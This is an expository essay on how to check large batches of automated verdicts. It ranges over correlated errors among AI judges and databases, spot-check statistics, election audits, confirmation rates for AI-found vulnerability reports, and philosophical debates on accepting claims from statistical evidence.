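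Errors in the answer key may account for part of the highest correlation in the table. When the key is wrong about a pair, every judge that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. If the key were wrong for 3 percent of the pairs, and each judge otherwise erred independently on 5 percent, the measured correlation would be 0.33. Hossain and colleagues deliberately corrupted up to 10 percent of the key and found little effect, but they did this for the small models, which make so many errors of their own that a few more hardly matter. Errors in the key matter much more for very accurate judges. Even so, a key with 3 percent errors would not explain a correlation of 0.56.

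### How one error becomes many entries

Databases create correlated errors by copying mistakes. Chemists published an incorrect structure for LuNiSn₄, a compound of lutetium, nickel and tin, despite obvious warning signs such as tin atoms impossibly close together. The Materials Project lists LuNiSn₄ with that structure, and lists five related compounds, in which another metal replaces lutetium, with the same type of structure.

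Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026, *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*) grew new crystals of LuNiSn₄ and used X-rays to show that the atoms are arranged differently, with the tin atoms of one layer joined in pairs. Their first measurements on four of the five related compounds suggest the same correction, but they have not yet fully worked out those structures.

The database's own energy calculations could have exposed the error, because the correct arrangement is lower in energy by 36 to 77 meV per atom, a small but not negligible difference. But the software adjusts the atoms only within the symmetry of the structure it starts from. Zhang and colleagues infer that the atoms moved part of the way towards the correct arrangement and could go no further. The calculation was therefore not an independent check on the published structure, because it relied on the same main assumption.

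MatterGen and a similar program, DiffCSP++, also failed to find the correct structure. Developers train such programs on databases like the Materials Project, so wrong entries can shape later predictions. The experiment doesn't show that wrong entries caused this failure, which may also have happened because neither program's training data could have included a structure of the correct type.

Protein databases have the same weakness on a larger scale. After a gene duplicates, the two copies can evolve different functions while remaining very similar, and changing a few amino acids may be enough to alter an enzyme's function. Software that copies labels between similar sequences then labels both proteins with the same function. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite estimates that such copying mislabels up to 80 percent of the members of some enzyme families, and that the problem has grown over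 time.

Suppose a curator gives one protein the wrong function and software copies it to 499 relatives. A biologist who looks up the family finds 500 entries that agree, but they contain only one piece of evidence. A program trained on them will probably repeat the error. If the curator later corrects the original entry, the other 499 stay wrong unless the database has recorded where each label came from.

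### Finding a checker that fails differently

Choosing models from different developers is the easiest way to try to make their errors independent, but the benefit is uncertain. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation among strong models from one company (0.40) as among those from several (0.42). Changing the style of the instructions did not help their small models either.

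The errors of strong and weak models had a correlation of only 0.07, so adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right less often than the three best models voting alone (91.5 percent compared with 93.3), because the small models made far more errors.

Kohli tried methods that give better judges more weight, but they closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when the methods could use the correct answers. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98 percent of the time, but the votes alone aren't enough to identify which one.

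Checking with a different physical method helps more, because its errors have different causes. Poor brightness measurements made some stars look like planets, but they had no effect on the spectra that later showed they were stars. But such methods are slow or impossible for most cases, which is why people rely on bulk verdicts. The nearest equivalent for AI judges is a check that doesn't use a language model. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes an earlier system that calls a logic solver whenever five models split three to two. This applies the extra check where it can change the outcome, but it never examines a case on which all the models agree. Kohli's judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on about 29 of them.

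People can also measure the correlation directly by planting known errors in a batch and counting how many both checkers miss. With 100 planted errors, the two checkers above should both miss about 6 if their correlation is 0.6 and about 1 if they are independent, which is usually enough to tell the difference. Planted cases can also test for false alarms. In earlier work, Xin rewrote 4,990 correct mathematical answers in equivalent forms, so any rejection was the verifier's mistake and nobody needed to review it.

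Such tests cover only the mistakes that someone thought to plant, so they leave out any subtle error that the checkers and the tester all fail to recognize. Knight and Leveson faced the same limit, because they scored their 27 programs against a 28th that they trusted. They thought it very unlikely that all 28 programs shared a fault, but their million tests could not have revealed one.

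## How many cases must people check, and which ones?

Planted errors show how well a checker works, but to estimate how many errors a real batch contains, people have to examine a sample of that batch. This is called a *spot check*. What they can conclude from it depends on how many cases they check and how they choose them.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose people draw 300 verdicts at random from a batch, check each one properly and find no errors. If 1 percent of the batch were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct verdicts in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent, and a higher error rate would make that chance even smaller. They can therefore be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the batch is wrong.

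For a clean sample of *n* cases, the limit is the error rate *p* at which such a sample would occur 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Thirty checks that find no errors support a claim that the error rate is under 10 percent, and it takes about 3,000 to support a claim that it is under 0.1 percent.

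The formula doesn't depend on the size of the batch, so the 300 checks support the same claim about ten thousand verdicts as about ten million, although 1 percent of ten million is 100,000 errors. *SignalCount* (2026) points out that the rule is slightly too cautious for a small batch, because people never draw the same case twice. If a batch of 1,000 contains ten errors, 300 checks miss all ten only 2.8 percent of the time.

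The result is an upper limit, not an estimate. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that nobody had in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such an effect look more common than it is.

A clean sample also provides little evidence about errors much rarer than its limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a safety test in which an AI model answers 520 prompts without a harmful response. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would pass 59 percent of the time, and one that does so half as often would pass 77 percent, so the test barely helps to tell them apart.

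If the sample contains errors, people must check more cases to support the same claim. Showing that the error rate is under 1 percent takes 473 checks if one error turns up and 628 if two do.

### What a small sample can tell us

A University of Florida group tried to make 34 predicted compounds and succeeded with 8, or 24 percent. The exact 95 percent interval for the underlying rate runs from 10.7 to 41.2 percent. If the rate were 10.7 percent, eight or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and if it were 41.2 percent, eight or fewer would be just as rare. The interval accounts only for chance and not for how the group chose its targets, which could shift the result further.

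Three laboratory tests of the 453 enzyme predictions for *E. coli* all succeeded, but curators who later examined all 453 judged 37 percent of them correct. At that rate, three random picks would all be right about 5 percent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Even if the three were a perfect random sample, their success could therefore rule out only rates below 37 percent, at the 5 percent level.

### Errors that come in groups

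Suppose a batch of a million verdicts contains 5,000 about one family of enzymes, and the program gets all 5,000 wrong and everything else right. A random sample of 300 misses the family 22 percent of the time (0.995³⁰⁰). The conclusion that the overall error rate is under 1 percent would still be correct, because the rate is 0.5 percent, but a biologist who studies that family would find that every verdict about it is wrong.

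Doubling the sample to 600 cuts the chance of missing the family to 5 percent. Even then, the sample will usually contain only a few of its members, which may look like isolated mistakes. When checkers find an error, they should examine other cases that resemble it or come from the same source. Ten more checks within the family would reveal the problem.

Groups also reduce the value of a sample if people draw several cases from each. It may be convenient to check ten claims from each of 30 papers, because a reader who has understood the paper can check all ten. If errors within a paper have a correlation of 0.5, the *effective sample size*, calculated like the effective number of judges, is

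300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 55.

The ten checks in each paper give about as much information as 1.8 independent checks, so a sample with no errors supports an upper limit on the error rate of roughly 5.5 percent instead of 1 percent. Checking all ten claims is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less than 1.8 times as much work as checking one claim in a new paper.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) allows for such groups when comparing reviewers' comments on 82 scientific papers. It calculates its margins of error by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random instead of single comments, so comments on the same paper stay together.

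### Checking some kinds of case more than others

People often want to spend more of their effort on doubtful cases. They can do this without distorting the error rate by dividing the batch into groups, called *strata*, and drawing a random sample from each. Suppose a program is confident about 9,000 of its 10,000 verdicts and unsure about the other 1,000. People check 100 of each and find 1 error among the confident verdicts and 30 among the unsure ones. Altogether, 31 of the 200 checked verdicts are wrong, or 15.5 percent. But confident verdicts make up 90 percent of the batch, so the correct estimate is

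0.9 × 1 percent + 0.1 × 30 percent = 3.9 percent.

This works even if the program's confidence is badly calibrated, because confidence only determines the groups. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on language models answering exam questions. One model, GPT-5.5, had answered 80.5 percent correctly. Repeated estimates of this figure, each based on 200 checked answers, were typically off by 4.6 percentage points when every confidence group received the same number of checks, and by 2.5 points when checks were in proportion to group size.

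A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Stratifying therefore helped only a little, and checking equal numbers from each group made the estimate worse, because many checks went to groups with few answers. Equal numbers can still make sense if the aim is to learn about each group separately.

Checkers can also review a larger share of the cases where a mistake would do more harm. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 verdicts affect patients, and a hospital checks 200 of those and 100 of the other 99,000. Each error found in the patient group represents 5 in the batch, and each error found in the other group represents 990. If the hospital finds six errors in the patient group and one in the other, the estimated total is 30 + 990 = 1,020, or about 1 percent. The hospital gets better information about the patient cases, but the overall rate is very uncertain because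 nearly all of the estimate comes from a single error.

Reweighting of this kind works only if every case had a known, nonzero chance of selection. If people check only the most interesting cases, the rest have no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for that. In the Florida test, for example, Di Gianluca and colleagues chose three filters after the fact, and 8 of the 11 targets that passed them had formed, compared with none of the other 23. If only a tenth of the entries in a database passed the filters, those rates would imply about 7 percent success for the whole database, compared with 24 percent among the 34 tested targets.

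### When the checker makes mistakes

All of this assumes that the checks are right. If people know how often a checker makes each kind of mistake, they can correct for it. The calculation is the same one that gave 10,000 true cases from 19,400 acceptances in the first worked example, with flagged cases in place of accepted ones. For an error rate *e*, it gives the *Rogan–Gladen formula*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests:

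*e* = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of errors caught − false alarm rate).

Suppose a checker catches 70 percent of errors and wrongly flags 2 percent of sound cases. If it flags 5 percent of all cases, the error rate among the verdicts is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02), or about 4.4 percent. In a batch of 1,000 verdicts, about 44 are wrong. The checker flags 31 of those and misses 13, and it also flags 19 sound cases.

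The answer again depends heavily on the assumed false alarm rate. If that rate is 4 percent, the corrected error rate falls from 4.4 to 1.5 percent, and if it is 5 percent, there may be no errors. Measuring the false alarm rate precisely enough takes many checks. If the checker wrongly flags 2 of 100 cases that people know to be sound, the exact interval for its false alarm rate is 0.2 to 7 percent, so the corrected error rate could be anywhere from zero to almost 7 percent. The formula also becomes unstable when a checker flags sound and false cases at similar rates, because the denominator is then close to zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

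*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the correction when one language model grades another. The judge can grade far more cases than people can, but people still need to label some to measure its mistakes. Choi and colleagues tested whether this approach saves human work compared with having people check a random sample, using 56 pairings of a judge and a model it graded. On text questions, only 6 pairings needed fewer human labels for the same precision, and on questions with images, none did.

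Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84 percent of the time when it judged GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have required about four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. A judge that accepts nearly every answer looks accurate when most answers are right, even if it can barely detect wrong ones.

The correction also assumes that the checker makes mistakes at the same rate on new cases as on the cases used to measure that rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers had made a similar point. The researchers measured its mistakes on 164 pairs of comments and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs compared two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the measured rates held for those comparisons too.

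### Combining human and machine labels

*Prediction-powered inference* is another way to use a fallible machine. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the machine's answer for the whole batch and use a human sample to correct it:

estimate = machine's average over the batch − (machine's average in the sample − human average in the sample).

Suppose a machine labels 23 percent of 100,000 claims as wrong. People check 500 of the claims, drawn at random, and find 100 wrong (20 percent). The machine had labelled 120 of the same 500 wrong (24 percent). The machine's figure is 4 points too high in the sample, so the estimate for the whole batch is 23 − 4 = 19 percent.

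The precision depends on how often the machine and the people disagree. If they disagree on 30 of the 500 claims, the 95 percent margin is 2.1 points on either side. The human labels alone would give a margin of 3.5 points, so adding the machine labels narrows the margin as much as about 850 more human checks would. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a model that explains half of the variation in the true answers roughly halves the number of human labels needed.

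The method assumes nothing about how good the machine is, but a poor machine helps little, and in the simplest version of the method it can make the estimate less precise than human checks alone. The checker in the earlier example, with its 2 percent false alarm rate, would reduce precision in a batch with only 1 percent errors, because most of its disagreements with people would be false alarms. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the machine's labels less weight when they don't help.

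Prediction-powered inference requires a human sample that represents the batch and wasn't used to train the machine. Even then, it estimates a property of the whole batch, so it can support a statement such as "about a fifth of these claims are wrong". In the example, about 19,000 of the claims are wrong, but the method can't turn any particular claim into an established finding because it doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

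### What happens when a sample fails

Factories have long used samples to decide whether to accept a shipment, a practice called *acceptance sampling*. The buyer and seller agree in advance on how many items to inspect and how many defects to allow. If they inspect 300 items and allow no defects, a bad shipment with 1 percent defects passes 4.9 percent of the time, but a good shipment with 0.1 percent defects passes only 74 percent of the time. Inspecting 628 items and allowing two defects mainly protects the seller of good products, because the good shipment now passes 97 percent of the time, while the bad one still passes 5 percent of the time.

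When a sample fails, the buyer can return the shipment or have someone inspect every item and replace the defective ones. If every failure leads to full inspection, the plan with 300 inspections keeps the long-run average defect rate of accepted goods below about 0.12 percent, however bad the incoming shipments are. Very bad shipments almost always fail, and the full inspection removes their defects. Industrial standards also call for stricter inspection of a supplier whose shipments keep failing.

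The rule must not let people correct the errors in a failed sample and then draw new samples until one is clean. Correcting a few cases hardly changes the error rate of a large batch. A batch with 1 percent errors has a 4.9 percent chance of passing on a single draw, but about a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten draws.

Election officials can keep adding to a sample without this problem by using a *risk-limiting audit*. They compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the reported result until the evidence is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong winner.

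One simple audit design for a race between two candidates uses a running score that begins at 1. Suppose the reported result is 56 to 44 percent. Each ballot for the reported winner multiplies the score by 1.12, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.88, which are twice the reported shares. The audit stops when the score reaches 20. If the race was actually a tie, each new ballot leaves the score unchanged on average, because 1.12 and 0.88 average to 1. Such a score has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching 20, however many ballots the officials examine, so the risk limit is 5 percent.

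If the reported result is right, this audit takes about 420 ballots on average. With a margin of 1 percentage point instead of 12, it would take about 60,000. As with the rule of three, the sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the electorate.

*Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that Texas began its first such audit in November 2026 and included a Senate race with a margin of about 12 points. Sixteen states already use the method. Colorado has required it since 2017, and its audits continue until they meet the risk limit or become a full hand count, according to Verified Voting.

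*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) argues that officials control the risk by calculating how strong the evidence is and, when it is weak, continuing the audit, up to a full count if necessary. The size of the first sample isn't important for this purpose. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) describes how the result of a full count replaces the reported result if the two differ.

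Neither practice fully applies to bulk verdicts, because both let people fall back on checking everything, and nobody can examine 241 million protein structures by hand. The equivalent of a full count is to refuse the batch and treat its verdicts as candidates until the developers have repaired the procedure, run it again and had people check a new random sample. An election audit is also a check on the overall result, so it can confirm the winner even if the machines misread some ballots, just as a sample can support the quality of a list that contains errors.

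### Anthropic's vulnerability reports

Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software for security flaws and found far more than people could check. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported on 7 April that professional reviewers had examined 198 of the model's reports. The reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases and came within one level in 98 percent. The group wrote that if this held for the rest, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

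These percentages measure agreement about how serious the flaws were, not whether they were real. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that Anthropic had not said how often the model raised a false alarm. This omission matters less than it seems for the April report, because most of the flaws in it were memory errors, which a tool called AddressSanitizer can detect when the program runs. Firefox's developers had earlier received 112 flaws of this kind found by a previous model, and all were real, which by the rule of three supports a false alarm rate below about 2.7 percent.

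The choice of reports is a bigger problem. If the 198 had been a random sample of independent reports, the 89 percent would have a margin of about 4 or 5 points on either side. But Carlini and colleagues describe sending the flaws with the highest severity to the reviewers, and they don't mention a random draw. Later figures measured different things:

| Date in 2026 | Findings reviewed | What the reviewers judged | Share |
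|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 198 reports | Same severity as the model's rating | 89 percent |
| 22 May | 1,752 that the model rated high or critical | Real | 90.6 percent |
| 22 May | The same 1,752 | Real, and high or critical | 62.4 percent |
| 2 November | 6,376 findings of all severities | Real | 94.2 percent |

The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Of the 1,587 flaws that proved real, reviewers lowered 493, or 31 percent, to medium or low severity. The 89 percent rate of exact agreement in April therefore did not hold for the reports that reviewers examined next, though the two groups of reports may have differed in other ways.

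Anthropic then used the May rate to estimate that reviewers would confirm nearly 3,900 of the model's 6,202 high or critical findings as high or critical. The estimate again assumes that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports a warning from the security company Echo that the reviewed findings were probably not a random sample and may have been the best candidates.

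Anthropic (2026) reports on its dashboard that its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent. Anthropic states that the process gives priority to critical and high-severity findings. Without an assumption about the 31,590 unreviewed candidates, the share of real flaws among all candidates could be anywhere from 16 percent, if all the unreviewed ones were false, to 99 percent, if all were real. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 94.2 percent confirmation rate alone isn't enough to determine the true share.

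What counts as a real finding also matters. In Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that the software's maintainers don't intend to fix. Ten reports of the same flaw provide only about as much evidence as one. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of one another.

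Maintainers have often rated findings as less severe than the model did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for findings that both the model and a maintainer had assessed. The model rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent high or critical. Garrity works for a company that sells vulnerability data, and these findings aren't a random sample, since maintainers usually publish a rating only when they issue an advisory. Still, the gap is in the same direction as the reviewers' downgrades in May.

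Anthropic has good reason to send the most serious findings to reviewers first, because an unrepaired critical flaw can do great harm. But it could also estimate the error rate by reviewing a random 300 of the 31,590 candidates, which would add less than 5 percent to the number of reviews already done. If 90 percent of those proved real, the estimate for the unreviewed candidates would have a margin of about plus or minus 3.4 percentage points. Dividing the sample among severity levels and types of flaw would also show where the false alarms are concentrated. The breakdown by type is useful because no tool like AddressSanitizer can confirm some flaws, such as those in a program's login rules.

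## Does a low error rate justify accepting each single case?

A random sample can show that about 1 percent of a list is wrong. Someone who wants to use one entry still needs an argument that leads from the list to that entry:

1. The procedure is reliable, so 99 percent of the cases it accepts are true.
2. The procedure accepted this case.
3. Nothing marks this case as unusual.
4. Therefore, people may accept this case without checking it.

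If the three premises hold, the verdict in this case has a 99 percent chance of being correct. Accepting it is a further step, and philosophers have disputed since the 1960s whether a high probability is enough to justify that step.

### Reliable for which cases?

People can know that a program is reliable without understanding how it works. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) discusses computations that are "epistemically opaque", meaning that a person can't follow and check all the steps that would justify the result. No one has time to check every step of a large simulation, so if justification required this, scientists would rarely be justified in believing one. Durán and Formanek propose *computational reliabilism*, the view that people are justified in believing a result if the process behind it is reliable. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: tests of the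 program, checks that its results hold up under changed assumptions, its record of success and failure, and expert knowledge.

All of this evidence comes from particular kinds of cases. A biologist who wants to know whether DeepECtransformer is right about an unknown *E. coli* protein should go by its 37 percent success rate on such proteins, not its 97 percent rate on familiar ones. But the biologist can't narrow the group indefinitely. A group that contains only this protein has a success rate of either 0 or 100 percent, and the biologist would have to check the case to find out which. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right group the *generality problem*. In practice, the first premise has to name a group narrow enough that its members resemble the case, but large enough that people have checked a fair number of them.

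Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises other difficulties, including whether anyone can judge an instrument's reliability without considering its internal features, and how opacity affects errors. Some errors, such as the codes that DeepECtransformer repeated for many proteins, become apparent only when people compare many results. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque AI applications don't fit the usual account of how scientists depend on one another through networks of trust. Smart, James and colleagues, in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, think that people already treat machine learning as reliabilists would, but that some uses of a model also need a moral justification. These objections limit what reliability can justify, but they don't show that a result from a well-tested program is poorly supported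 when the new case resembles the tested ones.

### Did it pass, and is it ordinary?

The second premise is easy to get wrong because people may have measured the reliability of a procedure that includes more than the program. For example, K2-92b passed vespa without passing the preliminary tests that vespa's good record depends on.

The third premise depends on how hard people have looked for warning signs. K2-399 b had a clear one in its Gaia data. A score near the cutoff is also a warning sign, because the error rate there is usually above average. In other cases, nothing looks unusual because nobody has collected the evidence that would reveal a problem. For example, a star with a hidden companion looks ordinary until someone takes a sharp image of it.

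### Each planet is probably real, but the whole list is probably not

Suppose all three premises hold for the 1,284 planets that Morton and colleagues validated statistically, and that people accept any claim with at least a 99 percent chance of being true. If each planet has an independent 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that all of them are real is

0.99¹²⁸⁴ ≈ 0.0000025,

or about 2.5 in a million. People who follow the rule will accept each planet and also accept that at least one of them is not a planet. Every claim passes the threshold, yet the claims can't all be true.

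The real list is more reliable than this, because many of its planets are far below the 1 percent limit. But even at 0.1 percent each, the chance that all 1,284 are real would be 28 percent. This assumes the errors are independent. If the planets were all real or all false together, the chance that the whole list is right would be 99 percent even at the 1 percent limit.

Henry Kyburg described the *lottery paradox* in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 percent chance of losing. If that chance is high enough to justify accepting that a ticket will lose, people may accept the same about every ticket. If they may also combine the claims they accept, they must accept that no ticket will win, although they know that one will.

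The planet list is closer to the *preface paradox*, which Makinson introduced in *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965). A careful author believes every statement in a new book but, having received corrections to earlier books, also believes that the new one contains a mistake. Astronomers are in this position, since they know that some validated planets have turned out to be stars. Makinson tentatively answers that each belief can be rational even if the set is not. He admits the unwelcome consequence that the author would have to change some beliefs to make the set rational.

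Kyburg gave up the principle that someone who accepts several claims may always accept their combination. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, partly restores it as a "lossy" rule. The loss is limited, because the chance that a combined claim is false is at most the sum of the chances that its parts are false. An astronomer who needs three planets to be real, each with a 1 percent chance of being false, runs a risk of at most 3 percent, even if the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the chance that every planet on a list is real falls below half when the list reaches 69 planets. A calculation that uses the entire list should therefore allow for an expected number of errors instead of assuming there are none.

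Other philosophers have tried to keep the joining principle by adding conditions to the high-probability rule. Douven and Williamson (2006), in *Generalizing the lottery paradox*, show that a broad class of these repairs fails because they allow acceptance only when the probability is 100 percent, which no planet would reach.

Smith, in *The Hardest Paradox for Closure*, considers an author who learns from an infallible referee that exactly one claim in a book is false, but not which one. Smith argues that the author should give up only the claims that had the weakest support. A similar result holds for planets. Suppose a list contains ten planets that each have a 0.9 percent chance of being false and 90 that each have a 0.001 percent chance, all independent. If astronomers learn that exactly one of the 100 is false, the chance rises to 9.9 percent for each of the ten weak planets but only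 to about 0.01 percent for each of the others. The ten should become candidates again, and the 90 can stay on the list. Astronomers can make this correction only if they kept each planet's probability, because a list that records only "accepted" doesn't show which entries are weak.

### Evidence about stars in general and evidence about this star

Some philosophers think a high probability based on bare statistics is not enough to justify accepting even one case. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, describes a driver who crashes while avoiding a cab whose colour she couldn't see. Six out of ten cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab, so there is a 60 percent chance the company was responsible. Civil courts normally require only a probability above 50 percent, yet most people are uncomfortable with making Red Cab pay.

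Thomson suspects that they want *individualized evidence*, which has a suitable causal connection with the fact it supports. If a witness thought the cab looked red, its being red would explain that impression. Red Cab's share of the traffic has no such connection with this accident. Some statistics can count as individualized evidence. For example, statistics on a company's workforce can be individualized evidence that it rejected an applicant because of race, since an intention to discriminate would explain both.

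A validated planet has some evidence of each kind. In the earlier worked example, the population figures alone gave an 81 percent chance that a dip came from a planet, which is like knowing Red Cab's share of the traffic. The shape of the dip raised the chance to 99.4 percent. Shape is individualized evidence, because a planet moving quickly onto the star's disc would cause the steep sides. But the dip alone is not individualized evidence for a planet if an eclipsing binary would have produced the same one. It shows only that something dimmed the light, just as the driver's testimony shows only that a cab came towards her.

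*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) proposes testing instead whether a belief is *sensitive*, meaning that the person most probably would not have held it had it been false. Suppose two people each believe their lottery ticket lost, and each has a one in a million chance of being wrong. The first relies only on the odds of the lottery, while the second has read the winning numbers in a newspaper, which could contain a misprint. Most people would say that only the second person knows the ticket lost. If the second ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have shown this, but the odds on the first ticket would have been the same whether or not it won.

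Sensitivity corresponds roughly to a low false positive rate, which is different from high precision. If 99 percent of the cases in a population are true, a program that accepts every case has a precision of 99 percent, but none of its verdicts are sensitive because it also accepts every false case.

Whether a verdict about a planet is sensitive depends on what else could have caused the dip. If the target star were a grazing binary, vespa would probably have rejected the candidate because of its V-shaped dip. If a small planet's star had a wide companion, a sharp image would probably have shown it. But a pair of dim stars very close to the target can escape both tests, as happened with K2-399 b.

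Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, objects that a court can't tell from the evidence before it whether that evidence is sensitive. A witness who seems honest may correctly identify a bus but, because of a grudge, have been ready to lie if it had belonged to another company. The testimony is then insensitive, but a court that doesn't know about the grudge may reasonably rely on it. Astronomers have the same difficulty, because to judge sensitivity they would need to know which companions they had missed. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, reply to counterexamples but also doubt that theories of knowledge should have much influence on legal policy.

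In *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010), Smith imagines a computer that picks its background colour at random and shows blue 999,999 times in a million. Someone who knows the odds but hasn't seen the screen is more likely to be right about the colour than someone who looks, because people misperceive colours more often than once in a million times. But if the screen looks blue and isn't, there must be an explanation, such as coloured lighting, whereas a random choice of red needs none. Evidence gives a claim *normic support* if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. Smith holds that a belief needs normic support to be justified, however probable it is.

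By this test, a low false positive probability alone doesn't justify believing that an object is a planet, only that it very probably is. A background binary along the same line of sight is rare, but it needs no more explanation than a planet does. Kepler-452b is an even clearer case, because a few kinks in the light curve can line up by chance. A sharp image does give normic support to the claim that the star has no bright, wide companion, because one would show up unless something had gone wrong.

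But normic support is a poor guide to how often a list is wrong. In Smith's sense of "normal", Tim is normally home by six even if roadworks delay him every day. A program could be "normally" right in this sense and still be wrong most of the time. Claims that each have normic support also have it when combined, so people with normic support for each planet would have it for the claim that the list contains no errors. Littlejohn (2020), in *Justification knowledge and normality*, objects that the account gives the wrong result in preface cases.

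Enoch and colleagues rank accuracy above knowledge. They ask which legal system a parent would choose for their children, and pick one that convicts fewer innocent people over one that convicts only on sensitive evidence. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) also argues that reasons unrelated to accuracy don't straightforwardly show that statistical evidence is insufficient for legal responsibility. This seems right for planets too, since misclassifying a star wrongs no one.

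But accuracy is itself a reason to prefer evidence about the particular case. If the share of true cases falls from 99 to 50 percent, the program that accepts everything will be wrong half the time. The program in the first section, which accepts 95 percent of true cases and 1 percent of false ones, will still be right in 99 percent of the cases it accepts.

### Isn't confirmation just another probability?

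Defenders of validation can reply that a second detection doesn't bring certainty either. Enoch and colleagues make the same point about witnesses. If a witness is 70 percent reliable, about 30 of every 100 buses she attributes to one company will belong to another. Measurements of a star's wobble can also mislead, because dark spots on a rotating star can imitate the pull of a small planet.

The reply is correct, but it leaves out what happens when the first calculation is wrong. Suppose a candidate has a stated false positive probability of 1 percent, so the odds are 99 to 1 that it is a planet. A wobble measurement gives the expected result for 95 percent of real planets and 1 percent of false ones, so getting that result multiplies the odds by 95, to about 9,400 to 1. Suppose instead that the calculation omitted a common type of binary star and the actual false positive probability was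 10 percent. The odds then start at 9 to 1, but the same result still raises them to 855 to 1.

A second statistical program might help much less, because it may repeat the first one's mistake. Confirmation also adds less when the second observation is weak or shares an assumption with the first, so a planet labelled "confirmed" isn't necessarily more certain than one labelled "validated".

### Accepting a claim without believing it

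In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguishes belief from acceptance, two attitudes that discussions of the paradoxes tend to conflate. Believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true, which people can't simply decide to do. Accepting a claim means adopting a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context. A lawyer preparing a defence can accept that the client is innocent without believing it.

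Treating an entry as an established finding is what Cohen calls acceptance. An astronomer can use a validated planet to plan observations while believing only that it is very probably real, and can refuse to use it as the sole evidence for a new theory of planet formation. Much of the dispute over bare statistics is about what people may believe or claim to know, so it doesn't settle what they may accept for a limited purpose.

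Cohen's distinction doesn't fully resolve the lottery paradox. On his account, people who accept several premises are committed to whatever they can see follows from them. Someone who accepts all 1,284 planets as real in one calculation is therefore committed to a list with no errors. The solution is to accept each planet for separate purposes and use the error rate for any purpose that involves the whole list.

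### Who decides how sure is sure enough?

If acceptance depends on purpose, someone has to choose a threshold for each purpose. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments when they choose one. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison should take far more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

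Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave acceptance to others. The same batch of vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a single decision to accept it as safe wouldn't suit both uses. Jeffrey's proposal fits bulk verdicts well, because a program can attach a probability to each entry and its maker can't foresee every use. An entry with a 2 percent chance of being false may be good enough for a survey but not for a medical decision.

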